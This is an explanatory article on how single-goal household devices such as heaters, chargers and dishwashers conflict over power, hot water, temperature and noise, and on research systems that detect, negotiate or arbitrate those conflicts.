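# Single-objective devices in a shared household: conflict, negotiation and arbitration

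## Devices with one goal each in a shared home

A single-objective device is a household appliance whose control software works toward one measurable goal. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, a car charger fills a battery by a set hour, and a dishwasher cleans a load of dishes. Each goal is reasonable on its own, but the devices share an electrical supply, a hot water tank and the same few rooms, so one device can interfere with another. Researchers have studied this problem since the late 1990s, mostly in home automation and multi-agent systems (programs that act independently in a common environment), and they borrow heavily from economics.

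A device agent is software that controls one household device, or sends requests on that device's behalf, and pursues one objective. The objective is the single quantity that the agent tries to improve, such as how close the living room stays to 21 °C. Both a thermostat with a few lines of code and a language model that runs the heating count as device agents. The residents' intent is what the people who live in the home want from it as a whole. This is broader than the list of objectives and can include, for example, an undisturbed phone call, which perhaps no device in the house measures.

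### How homes came to hold so many agents

*A Multi-Agent Architecture For Intelligent Building Sensing and Control* (Sharples, Callaghan and Clarke, 1999) describes a University of Essex system with one agent in each room rather than one in each appliance, because people's needs tend to depend on the kind of room they are in. Each agent was a small processor that read the room's sensors, controlled its lights and heating, and learned the habits of its occupants. The agents could alert each other to a fire or an intruder over a network. The researchers called this a third generation of intelligent building. First-generation buildings had separate, unconnected self-regulating systems, such as heating and security.

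In *The Intelligent Home Testbed*, Lesser, Atighetchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts gave each major appliance in a simulated home its own agent. They did so because they thought it likely that future appliances would come "packaged with their own intelligent control software", that the controllers would probably differ from one appliance to the next, and that a common protocol would connect them.

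The Essex group soon took the same approach. In *The Cognitive Disappearance of the Computer*, Callaghan, Colley and colleagues (2001) used the name "embedded-agent" for a computer inside an everyday object that does some of the reasoning, planning or learning its user would otherwise have to do. The aim was that people would not need to read a manual. Such an object would normally have only enough intelligence for its own task, and the hardware of the time left little room for more. They estimated that a typical embedded computer would cost £20 to £50 and have one or two megabytes of memory. By 2004 the group had a furnished student bedsit, the iDorm, where they could vary the arrangement from one agent for the whole room to one agent per device (Callaghan, Clarke and colleagues, *Inhabited intelligent environments*).

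Memory is now cheap, but household devices still tend to have one goal each. The more likely cause today is commercial. A company that sells dishwashers writes software for dishwashers, and a household buys its appliances years apart from different companies, so nobody designs them as a set.

The first part of the Massachusetts forecast has come true. Samsung's 2026 software update even brings the AI services of that year's new models to some older refrigerators and washing machines, according to *삼성, 5년된 냉장고·세탁기에도 최신 AI 접목* (류, 2026), a report in a Korean technology newspaper. The common protocol is further off. Matter, an industry standard, connects devices of different brands, but many products already in homes do not support it. Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home*, a market research report on the United States, finds that as device counts rise, households add apps and control platforms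 instead of settling on one.

The number of such homes is harder to estimate. Parks Associates reports that 49% of US internet households have at least one core smart home product, and that 26 million households have six or more devices. Parks Associates' *the connected home has entered its replacement era* gives a larger figure, an average of 17.8 connected devices per household, but this includes phones, laptops and earbuds, which seldom compete for anything. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 35% of US adults said they had a speaker that uses AI, 18% a doorbell, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% a thermostat. The thermostat, the least common of the four, is the only one that controls a large electrical or heating load. However, a device agent need not use AI. An ordinary water heater with a thermostat already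 pursues a single objective, so counts of smart products miss many relevant machines.

Conflicts between devices matter more when they involve electric cars, heat pumps, solar panels and home batteries, because these handle so much energy. *Making home energy management work for consumers*, from the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, gives the example of a home that buys expensive peak-hour power for its heating while its battery sells power to the grid. Neither device is faulty, but the household pays more than it had to.

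### Conflicts between devices and conflicts between people

Two or more devices conflict when their actions cannot all have their intended effect. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a window controlled by two programs. The heating software sends a command to close it whenever the air conditioning is on, and the ventilation software sends a command to open it for fresh air. The two commands conflict even though each program is correct given its own goal.

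By contrast, *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (Chaki, Bouguettaya and Lakhdari, 2024) describes a case with only one device, an air conditioner that works perfectly. One resident wants the living room at 20 °C and another wants it at 25 °C at the same time.

The difference affects what could count as a solution. Someone who lives alone can settle the window dispute by deciding how much warmth to give up for a little fresh air. Once the software has that preference, resolving the conflict is an engineering problem. The argument over 20 and 25 degrees can't be settled this way, because it requires weighing one person's wishes against another's. Each kind of conflict can also be mistaken for the other. If one resident set up the heating and another the ventilation, an apparent conflict between two programs is really a disagreement between the residents.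 Chaki and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one resident dims the lights and closes the curtains for a film, and another walks in and opens the blind for some daylight.

Chaki and colleagues count a disturbance as a conflict only when it exceeds what a particular resident tolerates. Television noise, for example, may be intolerable to someone who is studying but not matter to someone else.

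Scarcity is only one cause of conflict between devices. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), which concerns language-model agents on a power grid, lists several recurring causes of conflict among agents: misaligned goals, competition for shared resources, partial or differing information, fragmented authority, and timing. In the house where the battery sells power while the heating buys it, there is plenty of power, but no program controls both devices. This is a case of fragmented authority, and probably of missing information too.

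### Power divides and temperature does not

A shared resource is anything limited that several devices use. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, the standard survey by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, separates resources by how a system can hand them out. Electricity is divisible, so different agents can receive different fractions of it. Other resources are sharable, meaning several agents can hold the same item at once, as when several customers receive the same satellite photograph.

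Room temperature is shared in a stricter sense than power, since everybody present gets the same one. Noise is much the same. Two devices that both need power can split it or take turns, but two people in one living room cannot have 20 °C and 25 °C at the same time. They can settle on the midpoint, 22.5 °C, but whether that suits both of them, one or neither depends on their tolerances. It is the upper limit for a resident who accepts anything from 18.5 °C to 22.5 °C, a range that Chaki and colleagues use in one of their scenarios.

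Hot water behaves more like power, except that a tank stores it and a long shower empties the tank for everyone. Spare electrical capacity cannot be saved for later, so if a home could draw another kilowatt between six and seven in the evening and does not, it cannot use that capacity after seven.

### One hour with 9 kW to spare

An invented example shows how much it matters how a home settles such claims. The home can spare 9 kW from 18:00 to 19:00. Four devices are ready to start, and each must either run at full power for the whole hour or wait. The residents benefit to some degree from running each device now rather than later.

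| Device | Power needed | Value of running now rather than later |
|---|---|---|
| Car charger | 7 kW | €0.60 |
| Heat pump | 3 kW | €0.90 |
| Water heater | 3 kW | €0.50 |
| Dishwasher | 2 kW | €0.20 |
| All four | 15 kW | €2.20 |

Running all four devices together would take 15 kW, which is over the 9 kW limit, so at least one has to wait. Of the sixteen possible combinations, including the one in which nothing runs, ten fit within the limit. Of these, only two leave no room for another device. The heat pump, water heater and dishwasher together draw 8 kW and are worth €1.60, while the charger and dishwasher draw 9 kW and are worth €0.80.

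Suppose a resident comes home and plugs in the car, and the charger starts before anything else. It takes 7 kW, and the remaining 2 kW are enough for the dishwasher but not for the heat pump or the water heater. Although every agent works as designed, the home uses more of its power and gets half the value it could have had.

Serving the most valuable request first would have worked in this case. The heat pump would start, and the charger would no longer fit, but the water heater and dishwasher would. The same rule can fail in other cases. If charging now were worth €1.00, the rule would start the charger and then the dishwasher, for a total value of €1.20, when €1.60 was possible. This happens because running the charger leaves no room for two other devices that are worth more together than the charger is.

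Adding the euro values also assumes that they are independent. If the dishwasher draws its hot water from the tank, a wash without the water heater may be worth less than €0.20, and the table would need a separate figure for the pair.

### Three ways to call one outcome better

So far, "better" has meant more euros, but economists also use other measures. The most cautious is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes things better for at least one objective and worse for none. If the charger is running alone, adding the dishwasher is a Pareto improvement. An outcome that allows no further Pareto improvement is Pareto optimal. As Chevaleyre and colleagues point out, the test needs no numbers and no comparison between one agent's gains and another's, which makes it easy to accept but rather weak. Both of the full combinations are Pareto optimal. Once the charger has started, no Pareto improvement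 leads to the €1.60 plan, because stopping the car would lose €0.60 of charging, even though the heat pump and water heater would bring in €1.40. Payments between devices could in principle cover that loss.

The sum-of-values rule picks the plan with the highest total, even though the charger must then wait. Adding the values requires a common unit, which the agents do not start with, because the heat pump's objective is in degrees and the charger's is in kilowatt-hours. One remedy in Chevaleyre and colleagues is to divide each agent's value by the most it could get if it had all the resources to itself, so that every agent's maximum is 1. In the example, this erases the difference in how much the residents value each device. With only 3 kW to spare, the heat pump and the dishwasher would tie at 1 each, although the residents value the heat more than four times as highly.

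A third measure ranks plans by how well the worst-off objective fares. Here the two full plans tie, since each leaves at least one device with nothing. A refinement breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off objective, then the third. The charger's plan leaves two devices with nothing and the heat pump's plan leaves only one, so the heat pump's plan again ranks higher.

That agreement is partly luck. If the same evening were repeated for a month, a rule based on the sum would put the charger last every night, whereas a rule that protected the worst-off objective over the whole month would not. The charger itself has no claim to a turn, but the resident who drives to work in the morning may have one, so protecting the worst-off objective makes most sense where each objective represents a particular person.

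### Who arbitrates, and does the residents' intent survive?

Some arbiter always decides between conflicting requests, whether it is a rule, a program, a company or a person. When the charger starts first, the arbiter is the order in which the devices happened to switch on, a rule that nobody in the house chose. In 2001 Callaghan and colleagues asked whether a group of intelligent objects should have a master in overall charge or leave the decision to its members. Such a master is a coordinator, a single agent that receives every request and plans for all of them.

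Current designs combine several ways of resolving conflicts. *S5-SHB Agent* (2026) proposes a smart home with several specialised agents and an arbitration agent that steps in when two of them send different commands to one device. A command from the safety agent always takes priority. Otherwise, a language model decides, using inputs that include preferences. If that fails, the system uses a score based on each agent's record and fixed priority, and if necessary falls back on the fixed priority alone.

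Residents can also override the devices with a direct command that cancels what the devices decided. The Essex group held that an agent should immediately carry out any request from the person it serves, however perverse it looks, unless doing so would be unsafe. Callaghan and colleagues later called this treating the "user as king", and contrasted it with systems that trade comfort off against energy use and leave the user to put up with the result. The principle works well for someone who lives alone, but in the room where one person wants 20 °C and the other 25 °C, it means that whoever used the controls last sets the temperature.

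The first question about such a home is who arbitrates. The second is whether aggregation, which combines several objectives or preferences into one decision, preserves the residents' intent after it has been split into separate objectives. Lesser and colleagues reported early on that the priorities of their appliance agents did not always reflect the client's preferences.

The 9 kW example has the same weakness. Suppose a resident expects a difficult phone call at half past six and wants the kitchen quiet. No device has quiet as its objective, so the table has no row for it, and the plan worth €1.60 runs the dishwasher during the call. If quiet is worth more than 20 cents to the resident, the right plan is to run only the heat pump and the water heater, which is worth €1.40 in the table.

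## How devices interfere with one another and how conflicts are found

Residents mostly automate their homes with trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". For example, a rule might turn off the light when the television comes on. Huang and colleagues write such a rule as t → f. The trigger t is a list of conditions that must all hold. Conditions can concern the state of a device, a physical quantity such as temperature, the time, or a resident's presence in a room. The action f is one command to one device. The set E(D) contains the physical quantities that device D changes, which for a window include temperature and humidity.

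They use this notation to define five kinds of conflict between a rule t₁ → f₁ for device D₁ and a rule t₂ → f₂ for device D₂. In the table, ∈ means "is one of", and "∩ … ≠ ∅" means that two sets share at least one member.

| Kind of conflict | Formal condition | Household case |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation | f₁ activates D and f₂ deactivates the same D | High carbon dioxide opens the window, and high temperature closes it |
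| Preference | f₁ = f₂, but with different inputs | One rule sets the air conditioning to 20 °C, another to 23 °C |
| State impact | the state of D₁ after f₁ ∈ t₂ | The front door opens and a light comes on, and the light turns off a camera |
| Direct environment impact | E(D₁) ∩ t₂ ≠ ∅ | A humidifier dampens the air until the dehumidifier starts |
| Indirect environment impact | D₁ ≠ D₂ and E(D₁) ∩ E(D₂) ≠ ∅ | The air conditioning cools a room while an open window lets in summer heat |

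In the last three rows, no device receives contradictory commands. One rule controls a light and another controls a camera, but together they turn off the camera whenever anyone opens the front door.

The formulas are broader than the cases they are meant to capture. The first omits triggers, so it also fits a lamp that comes on at sunset and goes off at sunrise. The last specifies which quantities a device changes but not in which direction, so two heaters in the same room satisfy it. Huang and colleagues add in the text that the rules must act at the same time, and they refer to possible conflicts. A program that applied the formulas alone would raise many false alarms.

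*A conflicts’ classification for IoT-based services* (Ibrhim, Hassan and Nabil, 2021), which reviewed 63 studies from 2014 to 2020, classifies conflicts differently. It separates rules from policies, which are limits on what the whole system may do. "The door must be locked when nobody is home" is a policy, and a single rule that unlocks the door at five o'clock can violate it. The paper criticises many earlier classifications for leaving such violations out. Huang and colleagues include policies, but treat them as one more setting in which their five kinds of conflict occur.

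Several of the schemes that Ibrhim and colleagues review also list loops and repeated commands as separate types of conflict. Huang and colleagues have no separate category for loops, and they count repeated commands as actuation conflicts even though their formula requires opposite commands. Whether repetition matters depends on the device. A light that receives "on" twice stays on, but a pet feeder that receives "feed" twice may serve two meals. Timers can also make identical commands conflict. If one rule runs a fan for 15 minutes at noon and another runs it for 15 minutes when the air is stale, the noon timer can stop the fan before the second rule's 15 minutes are up.

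### A loop, state by state

When each rule's effect triggers the other rule, the devices may never settle. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a heater that warms a room until a motorised window opens, letting in cold air that brings the heater back on.

Suppose the heater turns on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C, while the window opens at 22 °C and closes at 19 °C. The night is cold enough that an open window cools the room faster than the heater can warm it.

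| Step | Room | Heater | Window | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | comes on | shut | The room warms |
| 2 | 22 °C | goes off | opens | The room cools quickly |
| 3 | 20 °C | comes on | still open | The room cools more slowly |
| 4 | 19 °C | still on | closes | The room warms, and step 2 follows again |

The heater keeps switching on and off, and the window keeps opening and closing, until the weather changes. A thermostat working alone also switches on and off, but the heat then escapes slowly through the walls instead of straight out of the window. Without the heater, the window would close at 19 °C and stay closed.

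Loops can also form between devices with no physical effect connecting them. In *Unwanted Periodic Behaviour in Pervasive Computing Environments*, Zamudio and Callaghan (2006) linked the problem to two features of automated homes: different people write the rules, and messages between devices take time to arrive. They called the result cyclic instability, a regular oscillation in device states. In *Coupling Analysis and Instability Prevention in Multi-Agent Systems* (2008), they mention flickering lights as a household symptom.

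The delays matter even with only two lamps. Suppose the hall lamp has a rule to match the stair lamp, and the stair lamp has a rule to match the hall lamp. Nothing happens while both are on or both are off. If someone then switches on only the hall lamp and both rules act at the same moment, the hall lamp goes off and the stair lamp comes on. A moment later they swap back. If one lamp reacts slightly faster, the two match after a single change and stay that way. Nobody could therefore tell from the rules alone whether the lamps will flicker, because that also depends on the starting state and the delays.

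The rules show whether flickering is possible. *Understanding and avoiding interaction‐based instability in pervasive computing environments* (Zamudio and Callaghan, 2009) uses a diagram called an Interaction Network, with a point for each device and an arrow wherever one device's state depends on another's. Devices can oscillate in this way only if the arrows form a closed loop. The lamps have such a loop, although they may still settle.

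They propose the Instability Prevention System (INPRES), which finds the loops and locks devices that are part of them. A locked device stays in its present state regardless of its rules. If INPRES locks the stair lamp, the hall lamp matches it once and the flickering stops.

The choice of device matters more in the heated room. Locking the window shut ends the loop and leaves ordinary thermostat control, but the air goes stale. Locking the heater off also ends the loop, but the room gets cold. Locking the heater on would not help, because the window would keep opening and closing. Later methods therefore try to lock as few devices as possible and to avoid locking the important ones. *A Comparison between Metaheuristics as Strategies for Minimizing Cyclic Instability* compares general-purpose search methods for reducing the oscillation and notes that designers of intelligent environments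 have paid little attention to the problem.

A diagram drawn only from the rules omits physical effects that aren't in them. The rules for the heater and the window both depend on a temperature sensor, so the diagram has arrows from the sensor to each device. The heater also warms the sensor, but this effect isn't in the rules, so the diagram has no arrow back to the sensor and doesn't show the loop.

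### Reading the rules and searching for danger

*IoTCOM*, by Alhanahnah, Stevens and colleagues, presents a detector that finds interactions between devices in stages. It first extracts the rules from a home's automation apps. Some of these apps are programs for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. Others are applets from IFTTT, a web service that links devices and online services through short trigger-action rules. In the programs, IoTCOM follows each path from a trigger to a command, records the conditions along the way and drops code that doesn't affect a device. For the applets, it uses keywords. It then puts all the rules into one format, where each trigger, condition and action consists of a device, an attribute and a value, such as a particular lock, its "locked" attribute and the value "unlocked".

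The next stage adds physical channels. IoTCOM lists which kinds of device can change temperature, light and motion, and which kinds of sensor detect each one. These lists allow it to connect a heater rule to a window rule through temperature. The lists are crude. An ordinary switch is listed as able to change all three, presumably because it might power anything, and the researchers accept that their model overstates the physical links.

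IoTCOM then passes the rules and channels to Alloy, a program that tries every combination of settings up to a fixed size and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Of the 36 properties checked, seven are general patterns, such as a rule that ends up triggering itself, and 29 are specific dangers, such as a door or window that opens while the home is in "away" mode.

In the researchers' main example, a malicious app switches the house to "home" mode while the owner is out. This turns on the heater, a temperature sensor detects the heat, and another app opens the window of the empty house in response. Alloy outputs the starting settings and the chain of rules that leads to the danger. A simulator can then replay the chain, and in the researchers' test it reproduced the conflict in 17 of 18 groups of apps.

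On a benchmark of apps with known faults, IoTCOM found 15 of 16 violations and raised no false alarms, while Soteria, an earlier tool, found two-thirds. The comparison favours IoTCOM somewhat, since its designers wrote three of the benchmark's six groups of apps to test the physical channels that older tools do not check.

In a larger test, the researchers shuffled 3,732 published apps and applets into 622 groups of six, each representing one home. IoTCOM reported 2,883 violations, and about 72% of the groups broke at least one of the specific safety properties. In one case, an app locked the door when the resident left, which triggered an applet to unlock it again. In another, three lighting apps formed an endless loop. The first turned a lamp on, a light sensor detected the extra light and triggered the second to turn the lamps off, and that triggered the third to turn one back on.

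The researchers then checked 30 of the groups by hand. IoTCOM had found about 95% of the real violations in those groups, but only 48% of its reports were real. At that rate, roughly 1,400 of the 2,883 reports would be real. Many of the errors came from identifiers that several functions shared. One applet responded only to notifications from a particular weather service, but IoTCOM treated it as responding to any phone notification and reported a loop that could not occur.

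Even a correct report doesn't always indicate a fault. One of the most common patterns was an action that triggers another rule, and Alhanahnah and colleagues point out that people often build such chains on purpose. The shuffled groups of apps also give little idea of how common conflicts are in real homes, where a resident at least chooses each app with the others in mind.

### How much disturbance counts

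A search of this kind can show that an open window warms an air-conditioned room, but not whether anyone would mind. Chaki and colleagues therefore measure the size of the disturbance. They compare a room up to 5 °C too warm for 30 minutes with one up to 10 °C too warm for 10 minutes. The second has the higher peak, but the first lasts longer. Adding up the deviation over time accounts for both. If each room stayed at its peak throughout, the totals would be 150 degree-minutes for the first and 100 for the second.

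Past behaviour can indicate what a resident would tolerate. Chaki, Bouguettaya and Mistry (2020), in *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes*, estimated each person's acceptable range as the median of their earlier temperature settings, plus or minus one standard deviation (a measure of how much the settings vary). They counted a setting outside that range as a conflict. In their test, two residents' use of the air conditioning overlapped 352 times, and 53 of these overlaps were conflicts. The method found 45 of them, missed 8 and raised 9 false alarms. A fixed rule that any difference in temperature is a conflict found all 53 but raised 294 false alarms.

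The test was rather artificial. Records from shared homes were of little use, because people who live together have often compromised before they touch the controls, so those conflicts never show up in the data. The test instead used records of people who lived alone, with missing details such as temperature added. It also defined a true conflict as a difference of more than 3 °C. A detector with that one threshold and no learning would have scored perfectly, so the result mostly shows how poor the fixed definition was.

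### SHACR: a language model that proposes repairs

SHACR, the source of the heater and window example, uses a language model to find conflicts, explain them and suggest changes. Its designers argue that many conflicts depend on facts that aren't in the rules. For example, an energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug at night, but that plug powers the security camera. In another of their examples, a robot vacuum sets off the hallway motion sensor. One rule then marks the home as occupied, which triggers another rule that unlocks the front door.

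SHACR stores these facts in a knowledge graph, a network of rooms, devices, physical quantities and rules, with links showing what affects what. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests, receives the part of the graph for one apartment and sorts the conflicts it finds into three classes. Logical conflicts are contradictory commands to one device. Semantic conflicts arise through a shared physical quantity such as temperature. Physical conflicts involve longer chains of effects, like the one from the vacuum to the front door.

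The model explains each conflict to the resident by following the chain through the graph, then proposes a repair from a permitted list. It may change a trigger, add, remove or refine a condition, change an action, or adjust a rule's priority. It may not delete rules or invent devices, and SHACR applies nothing until the resident approves. A final check looks for any remaining contradiction between the two rules' commands to a shared device. This check suits logical conflicts, but it would find nothing in the vacuum example because the rules command different devices.

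Marghalani and colleagues tested detection on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. They took the rules from public collections and official documentation, and adapted some to fit. By their count, 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. For comparison, they ran the same language model on the text of the rules without the graph, and also ran their own reconstruction of IoTC², a 2019 detector that uses formal logic to look for contradictory commands.

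| Detector | Conflicting rules missed, of 88 | False alarms, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC² | 50 | 14 |
| Language model, rule text only | 46 | 14 |
| SHACR, no examples in the prompt | 18 | 20 |
| SHACR, three examples of conflicts | 9 | 20 |
| SHACR, three conflicts and four harmless cases | 9 | 0 |

The graph greatly reduced missed conflicts, although false alarms rose slightly. The seven examples in the last row helped the model without the graph much less, and it still missed 35 conflicts. The perfect score on false alarms deserves less weight because the researchers chose the four harmless cases to correct the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had been raising. They say the figure is probably optimistic for other homes.

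Semantic conflicts were the hardest for SHACR to detect. Without examples, it missed 15 of 31, compared with 4 of 38 logical conflicts. The heater and window loop is a semantic conflict, the type SHACR was most likely to miss. The apartments were also small, averaging about three rules each, and a house with fifty rules could contain much longer chains. The tests did not cover the model's proposed repairs, so it is unknown how often they would have suited the residents.

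### Which rule should give way

Some of IoTC²'s false alarms involved rules that oppose each other by design. One pair turned a plant lamp on below 200 lux (a unit of brightness) and off above 800 lux. A detector can dismiss that pair by establishing that the two triggers never hold at the same time. Another pair locked the front door when everyone was out and unlocked it when there was smoke. Those two commands can conflict, since a fire may start in an empty house. The pair counts as harmless only because somebody decided that in a fire, being able to get through the door matters more than security.

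Most household conflicts have no such obvious ranking. The conflict between the heater and the window has at least two simple repairs, both on SHACR's permitted list. The window could open at 24 °C instead of 22 °C, or the heater could go off at 21 °C instead of 22 °C. Either change ends the loop, and a detector would accept either. Raising the window setting keeps the room as warm as before but lets in less fresh air. Lowering the heater setting makes the room at most a degree cooler, and the window still opens when the sun warms the room to 22 °C. The better repair depends on whether the residents would rather give up a little warmth or a little fresh air, which can't be determined from the rules or the physics.

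## How appliances reserve and negotiate over power, hot water and quiet

Rewriting a rule settles a conflict for every future occasion. Appliances can also settle conflicts one at a time, by reserving what they need and negotiating when two need the same thing. This works best for power and hot water, because an appliance can often wait an hour or make do with less. The main early attempt was the simulated University of Massachusetts home, which *The UMASS Intelligent Home Project* (Lesser, Atighetchi and colleagues, 1999) describes more fully.

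### What a dishwasher can choose between

Each appliance agent in that home had a list of ways to do its job, with estimates of the quality, cost and duration of each. Quality is a score for the result, and the estimates are probabilities because results vary. *Enhancing Survivability with Distributed Adaptive Coordination* (Lesser, 2003) gives part of the list for a dishwasher. Slow loading takes 5 units of time and scores 10 for quality in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 9.5. Fast loading takes 2 units but scores 10 in only 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 6. An agent with time to spare would therefore load slowly, but one close to its deadline might not.

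The list also records which resources each option uses and what happens if they run short. If hot water is scarce, the dishwasher can run a cold cycle, which cleans less well, or it can wait. A trigger-action rule has only one action, so the device has no alternative if that action loses a conflict.

For example, when a room is too hot or too cold, the air conditioner's agent first checks whether the heater could do the job better. If not, it picks a fan and compressor level and requests the electricity and noise that level needs. The air conditioner starts if there is no conflict; otherwise, the agent reschedules, perhaps at a quieter setting.

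Treating noise as a resource lets the plan account for quiet even though no device has quiet as its objective. The simulated home had a limit of 120 dB, about as loud as a rock concert, which was too high to protect a phone call. A much lower limit between half past six and seven might have protected a call made during that time.

### Reservations that can be cancelled

Lesser and colleagues called their reservation system SHARP, the Simple Home Agent Resource Protocol. The water heater manages the hot water. When a dishwasher needs hot water, it sends a request with the amount, the duration and a priority, and the water heater accepts or refuses. If a more important request arrives later, the water heater can cancel a reservation it has already accepted, even in the middle of a wash. The dishwasher can then raise its priority, give up its claim or make a new request later. The priorities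 are meant to reflect the resident's wishes. Some people, for example, would rather have a hot shower than extra clean dishes.

No manager allocates electricity or noise in this home. An appliance announces to all the others what it plans to use, and any appliance with a conflicting reservation replies. If none replies, the appliance goes ahead. Treating silence as consent saves messages, but an agent that has crashed or lost its connection can't object, so other appliances will go ahead even when their plans conflict with its reservation.

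SHARP also assumes that the agents cooperate. Any agent can raise its own priority, so a manufacturer that wanted its dishwashers to finish first could program them to start with a high priority. Lesser and colleagues suggested that a market could set the priorities instead, partly to limit this kind of abuse.

### What happened in the simulations

For comparison, the researchers also ran the appliances without any coordination. Nine minutes into the simulation, the dishwasher's pre-rinse and the coffee maker's brewing, added to the other loads, took demand to 19 kW in a home that could supply only 15 kW. In a real house, this might have tripped a circuit breaker. When the researchers ignored the overload and let the simulation continue, the appliances later exceeded the noise limit by 10 dB. They noted that the uncoordinated run is not a realistic baseline, because in an ordinary home a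 person decides when to start each appliance.

In the coordinated runs, seven agents shared the home. Two rooms began at 10 °C and two at 32 °C, and the heater and air conditioner had to bring all four to about 24 °C. The table gives the main results from Lesser and colleagues.

| Run | Dishwasher tasks finished, of 4 | Dishwasher's messages about resources | Heating and cooling reach target |
|---|---|---|---|
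| Each appliance alone, with ample resources | 4 | 10 | Step 41 |
| All together, 140 gallons of hot water at the start | 2 | 10 | Step 77 |
| All together, a smaller tank that starts empty | 1 | 84 | Never |

The first row is a demanding standard because each appliance had the whole home to itself. Nobody worked out the best schedule for all seven agents, so it is unclear how many of the dishwasher's four tasks the home could have fitted in.

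In the last run, the dishwasher kept the rooms from reaching their target temperature, although neither the heater nor the air conditioner uses hot water. The dishwasher repeatedly reserved electricity, failed to get enough hot water, and released the electricity to try again later, a pattern known as thrashing. The heater and air conditioner were slow to respond when electricity became free, so some of it presumably went unused. An agent that reserved both power and hot water, or neither, would probably have caused less trouble.

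### Faults in the priorities

SHARP also had faults in how it handled priorities. A task that was already running had no advantage over one that had not started, so a more important request could interrupt the coffee maker halfway through. Many computer schedulers raise a task's priority after each interruption or as its deadline approaches, but SHARP did not. These faults had little effect on the heater, which could resume where it had left off. The coffee maker and the dishwasher did worst, because they had to complete a long series of steps and needed several resources at once.

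Better scheduling software could fix all of that. The harder problem was that the priorities did not always reflect the resident's preferences. This undermines the results, because a dropped dishwashing task is a failure only if the resident wanted those dishes done more than whatever ran instead. In another run, the researchers gave coffee the highest priority. The coffee maker got the resources it needed, but the rooms reached their target at step 90 instead of step 77. This was an improvement only if the resident wanted coffee enough to accept the delay, which the simulation did not measure. Lesser and colleagues concluded that SHARP "does not fare very well" even in a fairly simple home, although they cautioned that their data were very limited.

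One way to set priorities is to ask people. In *Competitive Agents for Intelligent Home Automation* (2017), Michalski, Pohling and Holthaus presented survey participants with pairs from 19 agent goals and asked which mattered more when the two conflicted. The 126 responses produced a ranking with safety first, then security, energy saving and comfort. In their system, a resource manager cancels or rejects the lower-ranked action, and a resident's command overrides every agent. For example, when everyone leaves the house, one agent turns the lights off to save energy, and another turns some on at random to deter burglars. The resource manager allows the second action because security ranks above energy saving.

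This ranking is easy to explain to a resident, but it is an average over people outside the household. It is also rigid, since any energy-saving goal takes priority over any comfort goal, even when the saving is small and the discomfort is great. A household with a newborn might want comfort to come first in the nursery.

### Requests that do not reflect a need

A correct priority does not help if the request itself is a mistake. Lesser's 2003 report includes a scenario in which a dishwasher gets stuck repeating its hot pre-rinse. Its reservation software still works, so it properly reserves hot water for every rinse, and every message follows the rules. Because the dishwasher has a higher priority than another appliance, that appliance gets no hot water.

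Under the proposed remedy, agents compare what happens with what they expect. When the water heater detects unusually high water use, it checks its records and sensors and rules out damaged equipment, a faulty sensor and an appliance taking water without reserving it. It then contacts the dishwasher, which has already detected that it is repeating one step too often. The water heater can now lower the dishwasher's priority or shut off its supply. In a variant, an attacker controls the dishwasher, which uses water without reserving it and cannot be relied on to report a fault, so the water heater must act on its own evidence.

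Agents can also reserve too often. If there is usually plenty of hot water, most of the messages about it are unnecessary. *Using Diagnosis to Learn Contextual Coordination Rules* (Horling and Lesser, 1999) describes a dishwasher that tracks how many of its requests succeed. If the share is above a threshold, the dishwasher stops reserving hot water and just uses it. If a wash later goes badly for lack of hot water, it can start reserving again. This saves messages, but an occasional load comes out dirty. A high success rate can also overstate how plentiful hot water is, since the requests may have succeeded only because other appliances planned around them.

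### Heaters that settle for less

A heater can run on part of its full power, so several heaters can share a shortage. *A Multi-Agent Home Automation System for Power Management* (Abras, Ploix and colleagues, 2006) describes MAHAS, a system designed around this idea. Every device has a satisfaction score from 0% to 100%. In the paper's example, a heater scores 0% at 18 °C and 100% at the desired 20 °C. When a device's score falls very low, for instance to 10%, it sends a call for help to the agent that manages the power supply.

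That agent asks each device how much power it would need to reach a high level of satisfaction. If the total is more than the supply, it lowers the level and asks again. The researchers give a message log for three 1,000 W heaters that share 2,100 W:

| Satisfaction requested | Heater 1 | Heater 2 | Heater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 W | 900 W | 900 W | 2,700 W |
| 80% | 700 W | 750 W | 800 W | 2,250 W |
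| 70% | 650 W | 600 W | 700 W | 1,950 W |

The third set of proposals fits within the supply, so the power agent accepts it, although a better allocation was available. In this log, every 10 W raises a heater's satisfaction by one percentage point, so heater 2 ends up at 60% and heater 3 at 70%, with 150 W left over. Giving each heater 700 W would have used exactly 2,100 W and put all three at 70%. The heaters also departed from the protocol, which calls for proposals that reach at least the requested level.

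Heater 2 started that negotiation by calling for help, and heater 1 soon started another. This time heaters 1 and 2 received 900 W each, and heater 3, which made no proposal, received nothing. The rooms stayed just above 18 °C. Each negotiation covers only 15 seconds, so no heater goes without power for long. By contrast, according to Abras and colleagues, a system that cuts off heaters in a fixed order of priority penalises the same room every time.

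MAHAS's designers also planned a slower mechanism that would look further ahead, for example by heating a room early or delaying the washing, to make emergencies rarer. The simulator for this mechanism was unfinished at the time. If no division of power satisfies the residents' limits, MAHAS prompts the residents to change them.

In MAHAS, a negotiation is successful when all the devices reach similar levels of satisfaction. This makes sense for three heaters with the same temperature scale. It is less clear that 70% satisfaction with a bedroom's temperature is equivalent to 70% satisfaction with a delayed load of washing, and someone has to define both scales.

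### A weighted compromise

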